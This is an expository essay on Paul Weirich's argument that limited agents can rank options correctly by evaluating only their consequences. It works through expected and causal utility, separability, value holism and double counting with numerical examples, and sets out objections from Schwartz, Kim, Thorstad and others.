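# Paul Weirich's defense of simplified decision models

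## Why complete evaluation of options is out of reach

Normative decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Its orthodox version is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the core of that theory as a maxim: under uncertainty, prefer the option with the greatest expected value, where "value" means value according to the agent. Following this maxim exactly takes an enormous amount of evaluation, because an option's value depends on everything the agent cares about in the world that the option would bring about.

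In *Models of Decision-Making: Simplifying Choices* (2015), Paul Weirich, a philosopher at the University of Missouri, asks how an agent with limited powers of thought can choose rationally if the standard theory requires a value for every world an option might bring about. He argues that, under certain conditions, the agent can compare small parts of what would follow from each option and still rank the options as a complete evaluation would.

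### Options, worlds and expected utility

An option is an act or decision open to the agent in a decision problem. An option's world is the possible world that would result if the agent took it. In *Change in the Decision Sciences*, Weirich (2018) represents such a world by a proposition that specifies, for every feature the agent cares about, whether the world has it. The proposition therefore omits facts the agent does not care about, such as the number of pebbles on a distant beach. The comprehensive utility of an option is the value the agent gives it when everything in its world counts.

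An agent who knew which world each option would bring about could simply pick the option with the best world. Most agents do not know this, so they need a probability for each world that might come about. The option's utility is then its expected utility, a probability-weighted sum over those worlds:

U(option) = Σ P(world, if the agent took the option) × U(world)

Weirich reads the probability causally, as the probability that the world would come about if the agent took the option. Causal decision theory reads it the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts this reading with an evidential one, on which an act matters merely as a sign of how things stand.

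Suppose Ana has a job offer in another city and cares only about whether her work is interesting and whether she lives near her sister. Her decision problem has four possible worlds, one for each combination of the two.

| World | Utility | Probability if she moves | Probability if she stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting work, sister nearby | 10 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Interesting work, sister far away | 6 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
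| Dull work, sister nearby | 4 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Dull work, sister far away | 0 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Multiplying and adding gives 5.0 for moving and 5.4 for staying, so she should stay.

Real people care about far more than two things. The lecture notes *Separability* build complete outcomes, or worlds, as Ana's table does, by joining each concern or its negation to all the others, so the number of worlds doubles with every added concern. Twenty independent yes-or-no concerns give 2^20, or 1,048,576, worlds. Valuing one world per second without stopping, an agent would need twelve days to value them all, and would still need a probability for each world under each option. Thirty concerns give more than a billion worlds, and valuing them would take 34 years. According to the publisher's description of Weirich's book, applying the classical theory means "computations far beyond an ordinary decision-maker's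 ability".

The count is a worst case, though. Ana's utilities are additive, since interesting work is worth 6 to her, her sister's company 4, and both together 10. She could have skipped the table and calculated the utility of moving as 0.7 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.0. An agent with twenty additive concerns would need twenty values, and twenty probabilities for each option, instead of a million of each. The agent may have to value every combination separately when there is complementarity, meaning that things are worth more or less together than their separate values suggest. Much of Weirich's project therefore depends on separability. A part of a world is separable when its value stays the same however the other parts are fixed. Even an agent with additive values may care about a great many things, including past events and the lives of distant strangers, and going through them all for every choice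 would be wasteful.

In an earlier article, *Utility and framing*, Weirich (2010) pointed out that the usual rules of rational choice assume that an option's utility covers everything relevant and that the agent has access to it. For a limited agent these two features conflict, because the more an evaluation covers, the harder it is to carry out.

Weirich does not require a utility-maximizing decision from limited agents who cannot identify one, or whose problem is too trivial to justify the effort of finding one. But an agent who has an easy way to find the best option loses this excuse. On this view, a good shortcut makes rationality more demanding because it raises the standard that the agent's choice has to meet.

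### Small worlds and the grand world

Leonard Savage, the statistician whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave expected utility theory its best-known axioms, saw the problem of size early. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, list the ingredients of his system: a set of possible states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts that assign a consequence to each state, and the preferences of an idealized rational agent over those acts. (Savage's "consequence" is whatever result an act has in a state, a broader notion than Weirich's, which comes up below.)

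Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Two states, "good" and "rotten", are enough for a useful table. This table is a small world because it leaves out, for instance, how fresh the eggs are. If a guest can taste the difference between a fresh egg and a stale one, the cook can split each state in two and get a larger world with four states. The grand world is the limit of such splitting, a description that leaves out nothing relevant.

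Savage defined a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", and the number of such states grows quickly with the number of acts and consequences. According to *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, a problem with *a* acts and *c* consequences needs at most *c* to the power *a* states, one for each way of assigning a consequence to every act. Two acts and two consequences give four states. If the consequences were the 1,048,576 worlds of the agent with twenty concerns, a choice between two acts could need 2 to the 40th power states, more than a trillion.

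Savage did not think that anyone should attempt a complete evaluation of options. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world, meaning one in which the agent can look before leaping. Binmore explains that the axioms require only consistency, but that consistency takes work. The agent starts from snap judgments, considers what she would believe on receiving each possible piece of new information, and revises the judgments that conflict. She can finish this job in a small world, but not in scientific research, where nobody can guess which possibilities people will later take seriously.

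Whether a world counts as small depends on the agent facing it. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) makes this precise for an agent with memory capacity M who is trying to learn which of N possible states is the true one. The world is small when N/M is small. In big worlds, the best policy in some environments is to ignore certain states and use the memory for the rest, which is never the best policy in a small world. The result concerns learning rather than the evaluation of options, but it clearly shows that leaving things out can be the right response to limited memory.

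The harder issue is whether the omitted detail could have changed the choice. Savage considered a small world satisfactory when it yields the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world, and he recognized that the probabilities can fail to match. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) attributes to him the ideal that a model implicitly contains every consideration it leaves out, so that making one explicit cannot change the decision. The paper rejects this ideal. It treats such reversals of a decision as "a fact of life" and responds to them by enlarging the model as deliberation goes on. Shafer moves further from Savage in *Savage Revisited* (1986). He holds that people construct small worlds as frameworks for judgment, and that an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy with a gambler in a game of chance, which may or may not be convincing in a particular case.

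Weirich shares Savage's aim but applies it to a different kind of omission. He looks for parts of an option's world that an agent can leave out and still be guaranteed the same ranking of the options.

### Idealizations and normative models

The guarantee holds inside an idealized model. An idealization is an assumption that theorists make to hold some factors fixed, and it is true in the model but not in the actual world. Weirich's example is Boyle's law, P₁V₁ = P₂V₂, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas on the assumption that its temperature stays constant. Dropping the assumption gives a more general law, P₁V₁/T₁ = P₂V₂/T₂, in which temperature can vary.

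A normative model gives principles for which choices are rational under its assumptions, and does not predict which choices people make. It usually describes an ideal agent, who is rational and has no cognitive limits except any included in the model. Whether people have such an agent's powers is an empirical question, but Weirich thinks argument alone can settle whether the principles are right for an agent who does. The principles may also fail when the assumptions don't hold. For example, if for every option there is a better one, then no option is best, and an agent is not irrational for failing to maximize utility.

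Weirich builds his models in stages. He begins with an agent who is cognitively ideal and fully informed, and who has a finite set of options with a precise utility for each. When he drops the assumption of full information, the agent evaluates options by their expected utility. He then assumes that the agent can evaluate considerations without effort only up to some limit, which makes partial evaluation useful. The other idealizations remain, including the finite set of options and the precise utilities. The agent can also still identify the relevant considerations without effort, which is an especially large idealization because working out what a choice would affect is often most of the labor of a hard decision.

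### The plan of the book

In *Models of Decision-Making*, Weirich distinguishes kinds of utility by their scope of evaluation, the range of considerations each includes. After an introduction, the book has chapters on separability, then on expected, intrinsic, temporal, spatiotemporal and causal utility.

| Kind of utility | What counts | What the agent leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive (expected, under uncertainty) | Everything the agent cares about in the option's world | Nothing |
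| Intrinsic | What an event logically implies | Whatever else would accompany or follow the event |
| Temporal | The option's future | The past |
| Spatiotemporal | The region the option could influence | The past, and future events too far away to influence |
| Causal | The option's consequences | Everything that would happen whichever option the agent took |

Unlike the three kinds of utility below it in the table, intrinsic utility restricts the grounds on which the agent values an event, whatever the event's place or time. The intrinsic utility of Ana's having interesting work, for example, does not include the pleasure of telling her sister about it. The account is based on basic intrinsic attitudes, which are desires or aversions toward something in itself that do not rest on any other such desire or aversion. An intrinsic evaluation of a whole world leaves nothing out, since a complete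 description of a world implies everything in it.

The last three chapters narrow what the agent must evaluate. Temporal utility drops the past, including costs the agent cannot recover. Weirich offers this as practical advice for people who have to decide quickly in *Difficult Decisions are Easier if Focus is on End Goal* (2015), a University of Missouri press release about the book. Spatiotemporal utility uses relativity to drop part of the future as well. If no influence travels faster than light, an option can affect only what a light signal sent at the moment of choice could reach. Causal utility counts only an option's consequences, which are events that would occur if the agent took the option and that some other option would prevent. Tomorrow's sunrise is in Ana's future and within her region of influence, but it is not a consequence of her moving because it will happen whatever she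 does.

### Three ways to simplify a choice

"Simplifying choices" could mean evaluating less of each option's world, listing fewer options, or describing outcomes more coarsely. The book is mainly about the first, and each can go wrong in a different way.

Partial evaluation keeps every option but reduces what the agent considers about each. Suppose that sixteen of an agent's twenty concerns will turn out the same whichever option she takes. Only the other four can make a difference, which leaves 16 combinations to consider instead of 1,048,576. She can safely ignore the constant ones if the value of the four does not depend on how the sixteen turn out. Otherwise she may rank the options wrongly, so Weirich has to argue for separability rather than assume it.

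A short list of options may omit the best one. If Ana could keep her present home and do the new job remotely, and this would be worth 8 to her, she won't discover it by comparing options worth 5.0 and 5.4, however carefully she does so. She loses nothing by using a short list only if no omitted option is better than the best listed one, and she can't establish that by comparing the listed options.

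Savage's small worlds contain coarse outcomes, so one label can cover results of different value. Suppose the cook values an omelet made with fresh eggs at 10 and one made with stale eggs at 4. One shop's eggs are fresh nine times in ten, and a cheaper shop's are fresh three times in ten. If the cook's only outcome is "omelet", the shops tie on quality, and a discount worth 1 gives the cheaper shop the higher score. If the outcomes specify freshness, the first shop scores 9.4 and the cheaper one 5.8, or 6.8 with the discount. The coarse label would have been harmless if the cook did not care about freshness, or if both shops had sold fresh eggs equally often.

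Partial evaluation also depends on the list of options, because what counts as a consequence of one option depends on the others. If every job Ana considers has long hours, long hours are not a consequence of taking any of them, and she can ignore the hours when comparing the jobs. If she adds a part-time job to the list, long hours become a consequence of taking any of the other jobs, so she has to count them.

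## Weirich's argument for comparing only consequences

Weirich defines an option's consequences as the events that would occur if it were chosen and that another option would prevent. He takes this definition from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of causal decision theory. By this definition an option is a consequence of itself, because the agent could have done something else. So if an act is tiresome to perform, the tiresomeness counts.

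Causal utility is the intrinsic utility of an option's consequences. Weirich tries to prove that ranking options by causal utility gives the same order as comparing whole worlds.

### The ranking proof

The proof relies on basic intrinsic attitudes. A father may want his son to do well both for its own sake and for the pleasure it would bring the father. Weirich treats these as two desires. The son's success does not logically imply the father's pleasure, so the desire for pleasure is not a reason to want the success for its own sake. The father's intrinsic desire for his son's success can therefore be basic.

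For an agent with full information, the proof runs as follows.

1. The agent's reasons for a basic intrinsic attitude do not include her other intrinsic attitudes. Its realization therefore has the same intrinsic utility whatever else happens.
2. The intrinsic utility of a set of events is the sum of the intrinsic utilities of the basic intrinsic attitudes that the set realizes.
3. The comprehensive utility of an option's world equals the world's intrinsic utility, since both cover everything in the world that the agent cares about.
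4. The world divides into the option's consequences and everything else. By additivity, the option's comprehensive utility is its causal utility plus the intrinsic utility of everything else.
5. "Everything else" consists of events that would occur whichever option the agent took. It is the same for all options, so it has the same intrinsic utility for all of them.

Writing U for comprehensive utility and CU for causal utility, it follows for any two options A and B that

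U(A) − U(B) = CU(A) − CU(B)

The two methods therefore agree on how far apart the options are, as well as on their order.

The argument depends mostly on additivity, in step 2. Even if health is always worth 5 to someone and wisdom always worth 8, she might value having both at 15. Weirich can allow for this only by attributing to her a further basic desire, worth 2, for having both. Additivity then holds, provided the list of basic attitudes is complete.

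Economists usually argue in the other direction, from separable preferences to additivity. The lecture notes *Separability* explain a theorem that Gérard Debreu proved in 1960. Suppose an agent has complete and transitive preferences over lists of at least three attributes. Leaving aside a technical condition for very large sets of lists, an additive utility function represents those preferences if and only if they are strongly separable, meaning that her ranking of two lists never depends on the entries they share. The notes describe a renter who prefers a central flat of 50 square meters to a beach flat of 40 when both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400. This renter cannot ignore the rent, even though it is the same for both flats. Weirich argues from the independence of the agent's reasons to additivity, and from additivity to the separability of consequences.

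He takes another route in *Intrinsic Utility's Compositionality* (2015). He first defends the norm that an ideal agent who is intrinsically indifferent between the consequences of two options should be intrinsically indifferent between the options' worlds. From this he derives that intrinsic utility is compositional, meaning that the values of a world's parts determine the value of the world. Compositionality is weaker than additivity and would not by itself guarantee the ranking, because it allows an option with better consequences to have a worse world.

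The proof also assumes that the agent has finitely many concerns and a precise utility for each, so that the sums exist. She must be rational, and her only cognitive limit must be on how many considerations she can process without effort. The consequences she counts must include every avoidable event that matters to her, however remote, and she must be able to identify the relevant considerations without effort. People meet these conditions only roughly, and whether AI systems do is a separate question.

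### John's decision to exercise

Weirich illustrates the proof with John, who is deciding whether to exercise. John's only basic intrinsic desires are to be healthy and to be wise. He will be healthy if and only if he exercises, and he will be wise whatever he does. Suppose health is worth 5 to him and wisdom 8. The comprehensive utility of exercising is then 13, and that of not exercising is 8. Only health is a consequence of his choice, so the causal utilities are 5 and 0. Leaving out wisdom lowers both utilities by 8, so the difference between them is still 5.

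Suppose that John is less sure about his health and gives it a probability of 0.8 if he exercises and 0.3 if he does not. The comprehensive utilities are 0.8 × 5 + 8 = 12 and 0.3 × 5 + 8 = 9.5. Leaving out wisdom, they are 4 and 1.5. The difference is 2.5 either way.

Strictly, 4 and 1.5 are a little too high to be causal utilities. The two probabilities add up to 1.1, so the probability that John would be healthy whichever option he chose is at least 0.1, and in that case his health is not a consequence of either option. If exercise can never make John unhealthy, that probability is 0.3, and the causal utilities are 2.5 and 0. The correction subtracts the same amount from each option's utility, so the difference is still 2.5.

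Weirich writes that the proof extends "straightforwardly" to incomplete information, and it does if the probabilities are causal. John can divide the possibilities into hypotheses that each specify which world every option would bring about. Under each hypothesis, the original proof applies, and the value of everything else is the same for all options. John's probability for a hypothesis does not depend on which option he is considering, so the average value of everything else is also the same for all options. An evidential decision theorist could not drop this average so easily. If John took exercising as a sign of wisdom, with a probability of wisdom of 0.9 if he exercises and 0.5 if he does not, wisdom would add 7.2 to the value of exercising and 4 to the value of not exercising.

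### When leaving something out changes the choice

In a harder version of the case in which John knows what will happen, the effort of exercising has a utility of −6. He is also writing a book, which he will finish only if he is both healthy and wise, and finishing it is worth 4 to him for its own sake. Since he will be wise anyway, finishing the book is a consequence of exercising. The causal utility of exercise is 5 + 4 − 6 = 3, against 0 for not exercising, so he should exercise. If John uses a coarser model that omits the book, exercise scores 5 − 6 = −1 and he does not exercise.

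This case doesn't count against the proof, because the coarse model breaks the condition that the consequences include every avoidable event that matters. But the mistake is easy to make. John's wisdom is unavoidable, so it drops out of the evaluation, yet he has to remember that he is wise in order to predict that he would finish the book. An agent may leave an unavoidable fact out of the sum and still sometimes need it to work out what each option would bring.

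Suppose next that John could take a daily walk, which would have the same benefits as exercise and cost only 2 in effort.

| Option | Health | Book | Effort | Causal utility | Causal utility without the book | Comprehensive utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 5 | 4 | −6 | 3 | −1 | 11 |
| Walk | 5 | 4 | −2 | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If John never thinks of walking, he correctly ranks exercise above doing neither but misses the best option. If he considered it, he would choose well even with the coarse model, which ranks walking first but puts the other two options in the wrong order.

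Adding an option normally doesn't change how the others rank. A new option can turn an event that was unavoidable into a consequence, but the event occurs under all the old options, so counting it changes their scores by the same amount. The ranking can change, however, if the agent cares about which options were available. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest chooses a piece of cake before someone else does. The guest politely takes the small piece when the only other piece is medium, but takes the medium piece when there is also a large one. The large piece reverses the order of the other two because taking the medium piece is no longer greedy. Such an agent can't safely leave out options, even to compare the ones that remain.

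### Complementarity and value holism

Value holists deny that the values of a thing's parts determine the value of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* traces the best-known version to G. E. Moore, who held in 1903 that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Moore's example was consciousness of a beautiful object, which he thought had great value although the consciousness and the object had little or none separately. If holism is right about what agents want, the value of an option's consequences might depend on things the agent cannot change, in which case she could not leave those things out of the comparison.

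Matched gloves are a simple example of complementarity. Suppose a woman wants both hands warm, so a single glove is worth nothing to her and a pair is worth 5. She already owns the left glove, and the right one costs 2. If she counts only the new glove and its price, buying it scores 0 − 2 = −2, and she doesn't buy it. But buying it would make both her hands warm, so the correct score is 5 − 2 = 3. The value of the right glove depends on whether she has the left one, but she wants gloves for the sake of warmth, so neither glove is the object of a basic intrinsic attitude.

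In Weirich's example, the complementary event is in the past. Someone wants to be the first king of Antarctica, which is possible only if the continent has never had a king. The value of becoming king now therefore seems to depend on history. Weirich answers that the consequence is becoming the *first* king. The agent uses knowledge of the past to work out whether the option has this consequence, and can then value the consequence without valuing the past. Separability requires only that the consequence keep its value under every way of fixing the other events that is compatible with it, and an earlier king is not compatible with it. If the agent is unsure about the history, they can weight the consequence's value by its probability. For example, if being first is worth 10 and there is a 0.7 probability that nobody has reigned before, the prospect is worth 7.

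The same treatment works for a drinker in *Separability* who likes wine occasionally but not every day. Drinking wine last night affects how much the drinker values a glass tonight, but the drinker can account for this by describing the possible consequences as "wine after a dry week" and "wine again".

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, considers a harder example, which the philosopher Graham Oddie based on Kant. Happiness makes things better when the happy person is virtuous, and worse when the person is vicious. Brown uses these values:

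| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Suppose an official who shares this view is deciding whether to grant someone a benefit that would make the person happy. The person's character is unavoidable and the happiness is a consequence, but the happiness adds 2 in one row and subtracts 2 in the other, so the official seems unable to leave character out of the evaluation.

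Oddie divides the outcomes differently. People get their just deserts if they are virtuous and happy, or vicious and unhappy. If virtue is worth 4 and just deserts are worth 2, the sums reproduce all four numbers in the table. When the official grants the benefit to a virtuous person, the consequence is that the person gets what he or she deserves, which is worth 2 regardless of anything else, so the person's virtue can be left out of the comparison. This is a good answer if the official values just deserts for their own sake. Otherwise, the division reproduces the numbers without reflecting what the official wants.

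### The charge of triviality

In each of these replies, Weirich's defender takes a consequence whose value appears to vary with something unavoidable and describes it more fully until the variation is gone. Critics can reasonably object that defining consequences so broadly makes the principle trivially true.

Brown gives the complaint a mathematical basis by proving that, whatever values someone assigns to complete outcomes, there are values for their parts that add up to them. In the Kantian example, one can assign −2 to its being false that the person is virtuous and happy, 0 to its being false that they are virtuous and unhappy, 2 to its being false that they are vicious and unhappy, and 4 to its being false that they are vicious and happy. For a virtuous and happy person, the last three are true, and their values add up to 6, as they should. The sums for the other outcomes are also correct,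 though hardly anyone wants such things for their own sake. Brown concludes that additivity places no significant constraint on how anyone values complete outcomes, so long as the parts are propositions.

Baccelli and Mongin find a similar weakness in attempts to save the axioms of decision theory by redescribing outcomes. Sen's guest appears to break the rule that an option chosen from a larger set should still be chosen from a smaller set that contains it. A defender can redescribe the pieces of cake as "largest", "next to largest" and so on, but this avoids the violation only because the smaller set no longer lies inside the larger one, so the rule no longer applies.

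A choice between two one-dollar bills shows that Weirich's principle has some content. The options have different consequences, since a different bill ends up in the agent's pocket, but she values those consequences equally. The principle therefore implies that she should be indifferent between the two worlds as wholes. A principle that applied only to options with identical consequences would not cover this case. But the case is an easy one, and a holist could accept the same conclusion.

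A better defense is that Weirich does not let the theorist choose the parts freely. They must be things toward which the agent has basic intrinsic attitudes, and those attitudes are facts about her. If John cares only about health and wisdom, he cannot rationally want health when he is wise and be averse to it when he is foolish. If he does, either he is irrational or the theorist has misidentified his basic desires. *Separability* suggests using failures of separability as a sign of such misidentification. The principle therefore has content when there is some evidence of what the agent wants that is independent of the choices the principle is supposed to guide. A theorist who adds a new basic desire after every failure makes additivity impossible to refute.

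Even then the ranking is correct, but the method saves less work. Brown mentions a view on which virtue and happiness together are better than any other combination, and the other three combinations are equally good. On Weirich's account, someone who held this view could have a single basic desire, for virtue and happiness together. If an agent had twenty concerns and every one of her desires was for a combination of all twenty, any difference between two options, however small, would change which combination came about. The whole combination would then be a consequence, and nothing could be left out of the comparison, so comparing consequences would be as much work as comparing worlds. Partial evaluation helps only to the extent that an agent's basic desires are for fairly small parts of the world.

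### Counting an event twice

Rich descriptions of consequences create a risk of double counting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a simple example. Three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30 make a whole worth 60. But each pair of goods is also part of the whole, and adding the values of the pairs as well gives 180. Summing only over basic attitudes avoids this mistake, provided that realizing one basic attitude never implies realizing another.

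The example of the first king of Antarctica can violate that proviso. Suppose the would-be king values being first at 10, values the continent's kingless past at 2, separately and for its own sake, and values the effort of taking the throne at −11. The past is kingless whatever he does, so his world is worth 10 + 2 − 11 = 1 if he takes the throne and 2 if he declines, which means he should decline.

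In the 2018 article, Weirich defines the intrinsic utility of a set of events as the sum over all the basic attitudes whose realization the set "entails". Being the first king entails that there was no king before. Read literally, the rule gives taking the throne a causal utility of 10 + 2 − 11 = 1, against 0 for declining, so the would-be king wrongly takes it. The rule counts the kingless past as part of a consequence of taking the throne, even though that past also belongs to the "everything else" that both options share.

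Weirich is aware of the general problem. His book's index lists double counting for both intrinsic and causal utility, and entailment among the realizations of basic intrinsic attitudes. One way to repair the 2018 rule is to include a realized attitude in causal utility only if the agent could have prevented its realization. Taking the throne then scores 10 − 11 = −1 and declining scores 0, which matches the ranking of the worlds. The alternative is to assume that no basic attitude's realization entails another's, but then the model no longer applies to an agent who wants to be the first king and also wants, for its own sake, there to have been no king before.

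## Whether idealized models misrepresent real agents

The ranking proof concerns an agent who has a definite list of basic desires, assigns a precise utility to each, and easily sees which of those desires a choice would affect. Few people are like this, and several critics argue that such models are therefore poor guides to how people should choose, as well as poor descriptions of how they do choose.

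### What formal models strip away

In *Why Rational Choice Theory Should Not Be the Standard for Good Decisions*, the psychologist Barry Schwartz directs this argument at expected utility theory, which he calls rational choice theory. Psychologists have spent half a century showing that people do not choose as the theory requires. Most concluded that people make mistakes, but Schwartz concludes that the theory is the wrong standard.

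Schwartz's main complaint is that the theory works only on a closed problem. Someone has to choose a few clearly defined options, separate them from the rest of the person's life, and put every consideration on a common scale. His example is deciding what to do on a free Saturday. If a trip to the beach is worth 100 in the sun and 10 in the rain, and the chance of sun is 80 percent, the trip has an expected utility of 82. But the person must first decide that the beach is an option and that the weather is what matters about it. Schwartz calls such decisions framing, and argues that the theory gives no guidance on them and therefore little guidance on how to value the options. He also thinks that attaching probabilities to outcomes in real life is often "at best wishful thinking and at worst sheer fantasy". In *Choose Wisely*, Schwartz and Schuldenfrei (2025) propose that people choose in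 light of their own "constellation of virtues".

Weirich can accept some of this. If someone cares what kind of person her Saturdays make her, that effect is part of the option's world, so comprehensive utility counts it. The figure of 82 omits it because the example is coarse. The point about framing is harder for him to accommodate, because somebody still has to notice that the choice bears on her character.

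### Preferences made for the occasion

A deeper worry is that people may have no fixed set of preferences for a model to simplify. Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, argues that people have no standard of better and worse that covers everything they could care about. A complete description of a world is too complex for anyone to grasp, so nobody has an attitude toward it, just as nobody finds a sound pleasant if it is too high to hear. Kim contrasts this with chess, where a best strategy exists even though nobody can work it out. If Kim is right, humans don't have the complete ranking that Weirich's shortcut is supposed to match.

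Weirich has a partial answer. On his account, an agent needs only a value for each basic desire, not an attitude toward a whole world, because the world's value is the sum of those values. Kim rejects the idea of building complex judgments from simple ones, partly because the probability of two things together does not follow from their separate probabilities. But when utilities are additive, an expected utility requires only the separate probabilities, as in Ana's short calculation. Kim's objection then depends on whether people's desires and beliefs stay the same as they consider more detail.

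Kim gives the example of Carl, who can spend a small inheritance on snorkeling in the Maldives or invest it for a chance at an expedition to Mount Everest. Suppose he values Everest at 10, the Maldives at 5 and no trip at 0, and gives the investment a 0.6 chance of success. Investing has an expected value of 6, so he prefers it. Then he realizes that he might not reach the summit. He puts the chance of reaching it at one half and values going and failing at −2. The expedition is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4, so investing has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and he should go to the Maldives.

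So far this is an ordinary correction, since Carl had valued the expedition as if reaching the summit were certain. But Kim adds that thinking about failure may lead Carl to care more about success relative to adventure. In that case, using the more detailed model has changed his desires, so it can't simply replace the coarse model as a better picture of what he wanted all along.

Experiments on preference reversals give this possibility some support. In one experiment that Kim describes, college students imagined two jobs that differed only in pay and vacation. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 days off, and Job B paid $36,500 with 5 days off. When asked to choose, 75 percent took Job B. The students also named the salary at which a job with 5 days off would be as attractive as Job A. Only 25 percent gave answers that implied a preference for Job B. Most of the others asked for more than $36,500,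 which means they valued the ten extra days off at more than $5,000. One explanation is that people give the more prominent feature more weight when trying to tell options apart than when trying to make them equal.

More detail would not remove this conflict, because both questions covered the same two features. The experiment doesn't show that basic desires change, since people mostly want a salary for the sake of other things. Weirich could also say that an ideal agent would give consistent answers. But a student would need to know which of the two answers was the mistake before she could use his model, and she could not learn that from the model itself.

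Kim's solution is to make the standard depend on a goal. For someone whose goal is to reach a meeting on time, only the time of arrival matters, so losing a shoe on the way is irrelevant. Weirich also allows agents to leave things out, but for different reasons. If the agent would mind losing the shoe, and would keep it by taking a taxi, Weirich has to count the loss as a consequence of taking the subway.

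### Weirich's reply

Weirich defends simplified normative models by arguing that they isolate factors, as Boyle's law does. He says that even when temperature varies, a gas tends to lose pressure as it expands, although heating can counteract this tendency. If the volume and the absolute temperature both double, the pressure stays the same, but it is half of what heating alone would have produced.

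Utility maximization is meant to work in the same way. It fully explains why a choice is rational within the model, but outside the model the explanation also depends on whether the agent's utilities are reasonable and whether she was able to find the best option in her circumstances. Real people often have good excuses for missing the best option, and the idealizations exclude those excuses. Weirich uses "irrational" in its ordinary sense, which implies blame, so a choice with a good excuse can be rational without being the best one.

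The principle that a rational choice maximizes utility also still holds each time Weirich relaxes an idealization. Dropping the assumption of full information changes only how the agent calculates utility, and dropping the assumption of unlimited processing capacity changes only how much she has to evaluate.

This defense is a good answer to the complaint that people differ from the agents in the model, but it does not answer Schwartz, who objects to the standard itself. It also assumes that the isolated factor works the same way when other factors are present. Weirich includes this condition in his definition of a well-constructed model, but that does not show that any particular model meets it.

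### Does the factor work the same way outside the model?

Idealized models sometimes misrepresent even gases. If someone compresses steam at a fixed temperature until it begins to condense, further compression leaves the pressure unchanged while steam and water are both present.

In a review of Weirich's 2004 book *Realistic Decision Theory*, Morton (2005) gives a reason to expect similar failures in decision-making. Theories of ideal rationality can direct people to do things that they are able to do, but that turn out badly unless they follow them with something too hard for them. Morton compares this to asking what Jesus would do, since Jesus could expose himself to temptations that other people should avoid.

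Suppose a year's gym membership costs 3, and a year of regular exercise would be worth 5 to John after allowing for the effort. An ideal John would join and keep going, for a gain of 2. The real John would give up after a week, so he would lose 3 by joining. Weirich's definition of consequences handles this case well, because John's giving up is one of the consequences of his joining. Morton's warning is therefore a reason not to copy an ideal agent's choice, but John can still evaluate his own options by their consequences. To do so, he has to predict his own lapses, which many people do badly.

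Errors of judgment cause more trouble for idealized models. An ideal agent never does worse by taking account of another relevant consideration, but a fallible one can. Suppose flat A is better than flat B by 3 on rent, which a tenant judges exactly, and worse by 1 on noise, which she misjudges by 4 in either direction with equal probability. Flat A is better by 2 overall, and she always picks it if she ignores noise. If she includes noise, her estimate of A's advantage is 6 half the time and −2 the other half, so she picks the wrong flat half the time and loses 1 on average. An ideal agent would know how unreliable the noise estimate was and discount it. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) cites research in which simpler decision rules reliably outperform more complex ones in some settings.

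The tenant's case doesn't undermine Weirich's claim that maximizing utility is a standard for judging her choice, since flat A is still the better flat. But it does undermine another of his claims, because counting every consequence is poor advice for her. The decision analyst Rex Brown (2012) draws a similar distinction in *Decision theory as an aid to private choice*. He holds that a person's ideal decisions would conform to decision theory, but that using models built on it may not be the most practical way to approach those decisions, since such models capture only some of the person's judgments, and those imperfectly.

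Thorstad also separates the choice from the thinking behind it, but he would not excuse the choice. He imagines someone who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and offers breakfast. She may pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one for nearly $150. Thorstad holds that her method was rational, given the time and effort a fuller search would take, but that her booking was irrational. On Weirich's view, if a better comparison was not worth the effort, she has an excuse and the booking was not irrational.

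Thorstad defends the harsher verdict with the case of a mother who is so occupied with food, work and school that she borrows too much, and her family is evicted. He thinks her family can blame her for the loan, which would make no sense if taking it had been rational. The case is not decisive, because the blame may be unfair if she had no attention to spare. Thorstad and Weirich can agree that the loan was not her best option and that she had good reason to direct her attention elsewhere. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about when to call a choice irrational.

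### The cost of finding out what matters

In Weirich's relaxed model, an agent still identifies the relevant considerations without effort. Suppose that an agent has twenty additive concerns and that her choice will affect four of them. She needs five minutes to work out whether and how the choice affects each concern, and one minute to value each result. A complete evaluation takes 20 × 5 + 20 × 1 = 120 minutes. Comparing only consequences takes 20 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 104 minutes, because she has to examine all twenty concerns to learn which four are affected. Weirich's model includes only the time spent valuing, which falls from 20 minutes to 4, so it gives a saving of 80 percent when she actually saves 13 percent.

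Simplifying saves the agent more effort when she can dismiss many concerns at once. She knows without investigating that her choice will not change the past, so this objection has little force against temporal utility. It is stronger against causal utility, because she usually has to find out which future events she could prevent.

Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, treats choosing how to represent a decision as part of the theory of rational choice. On his account, a good representation balances the quality of the resulting choice against the effort of reaching it. A feature should be included if the choice is sensitive to it and the agent can judge it. The chance of rain matters to whether someone should take an umbrella, but if she has no idea how likely rain is, a model that requires its probability will not help her. Sometimes people can't identify their options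 or the relevant factors at all, and Bradley thinks standard theory is then inapplicable rather than false.

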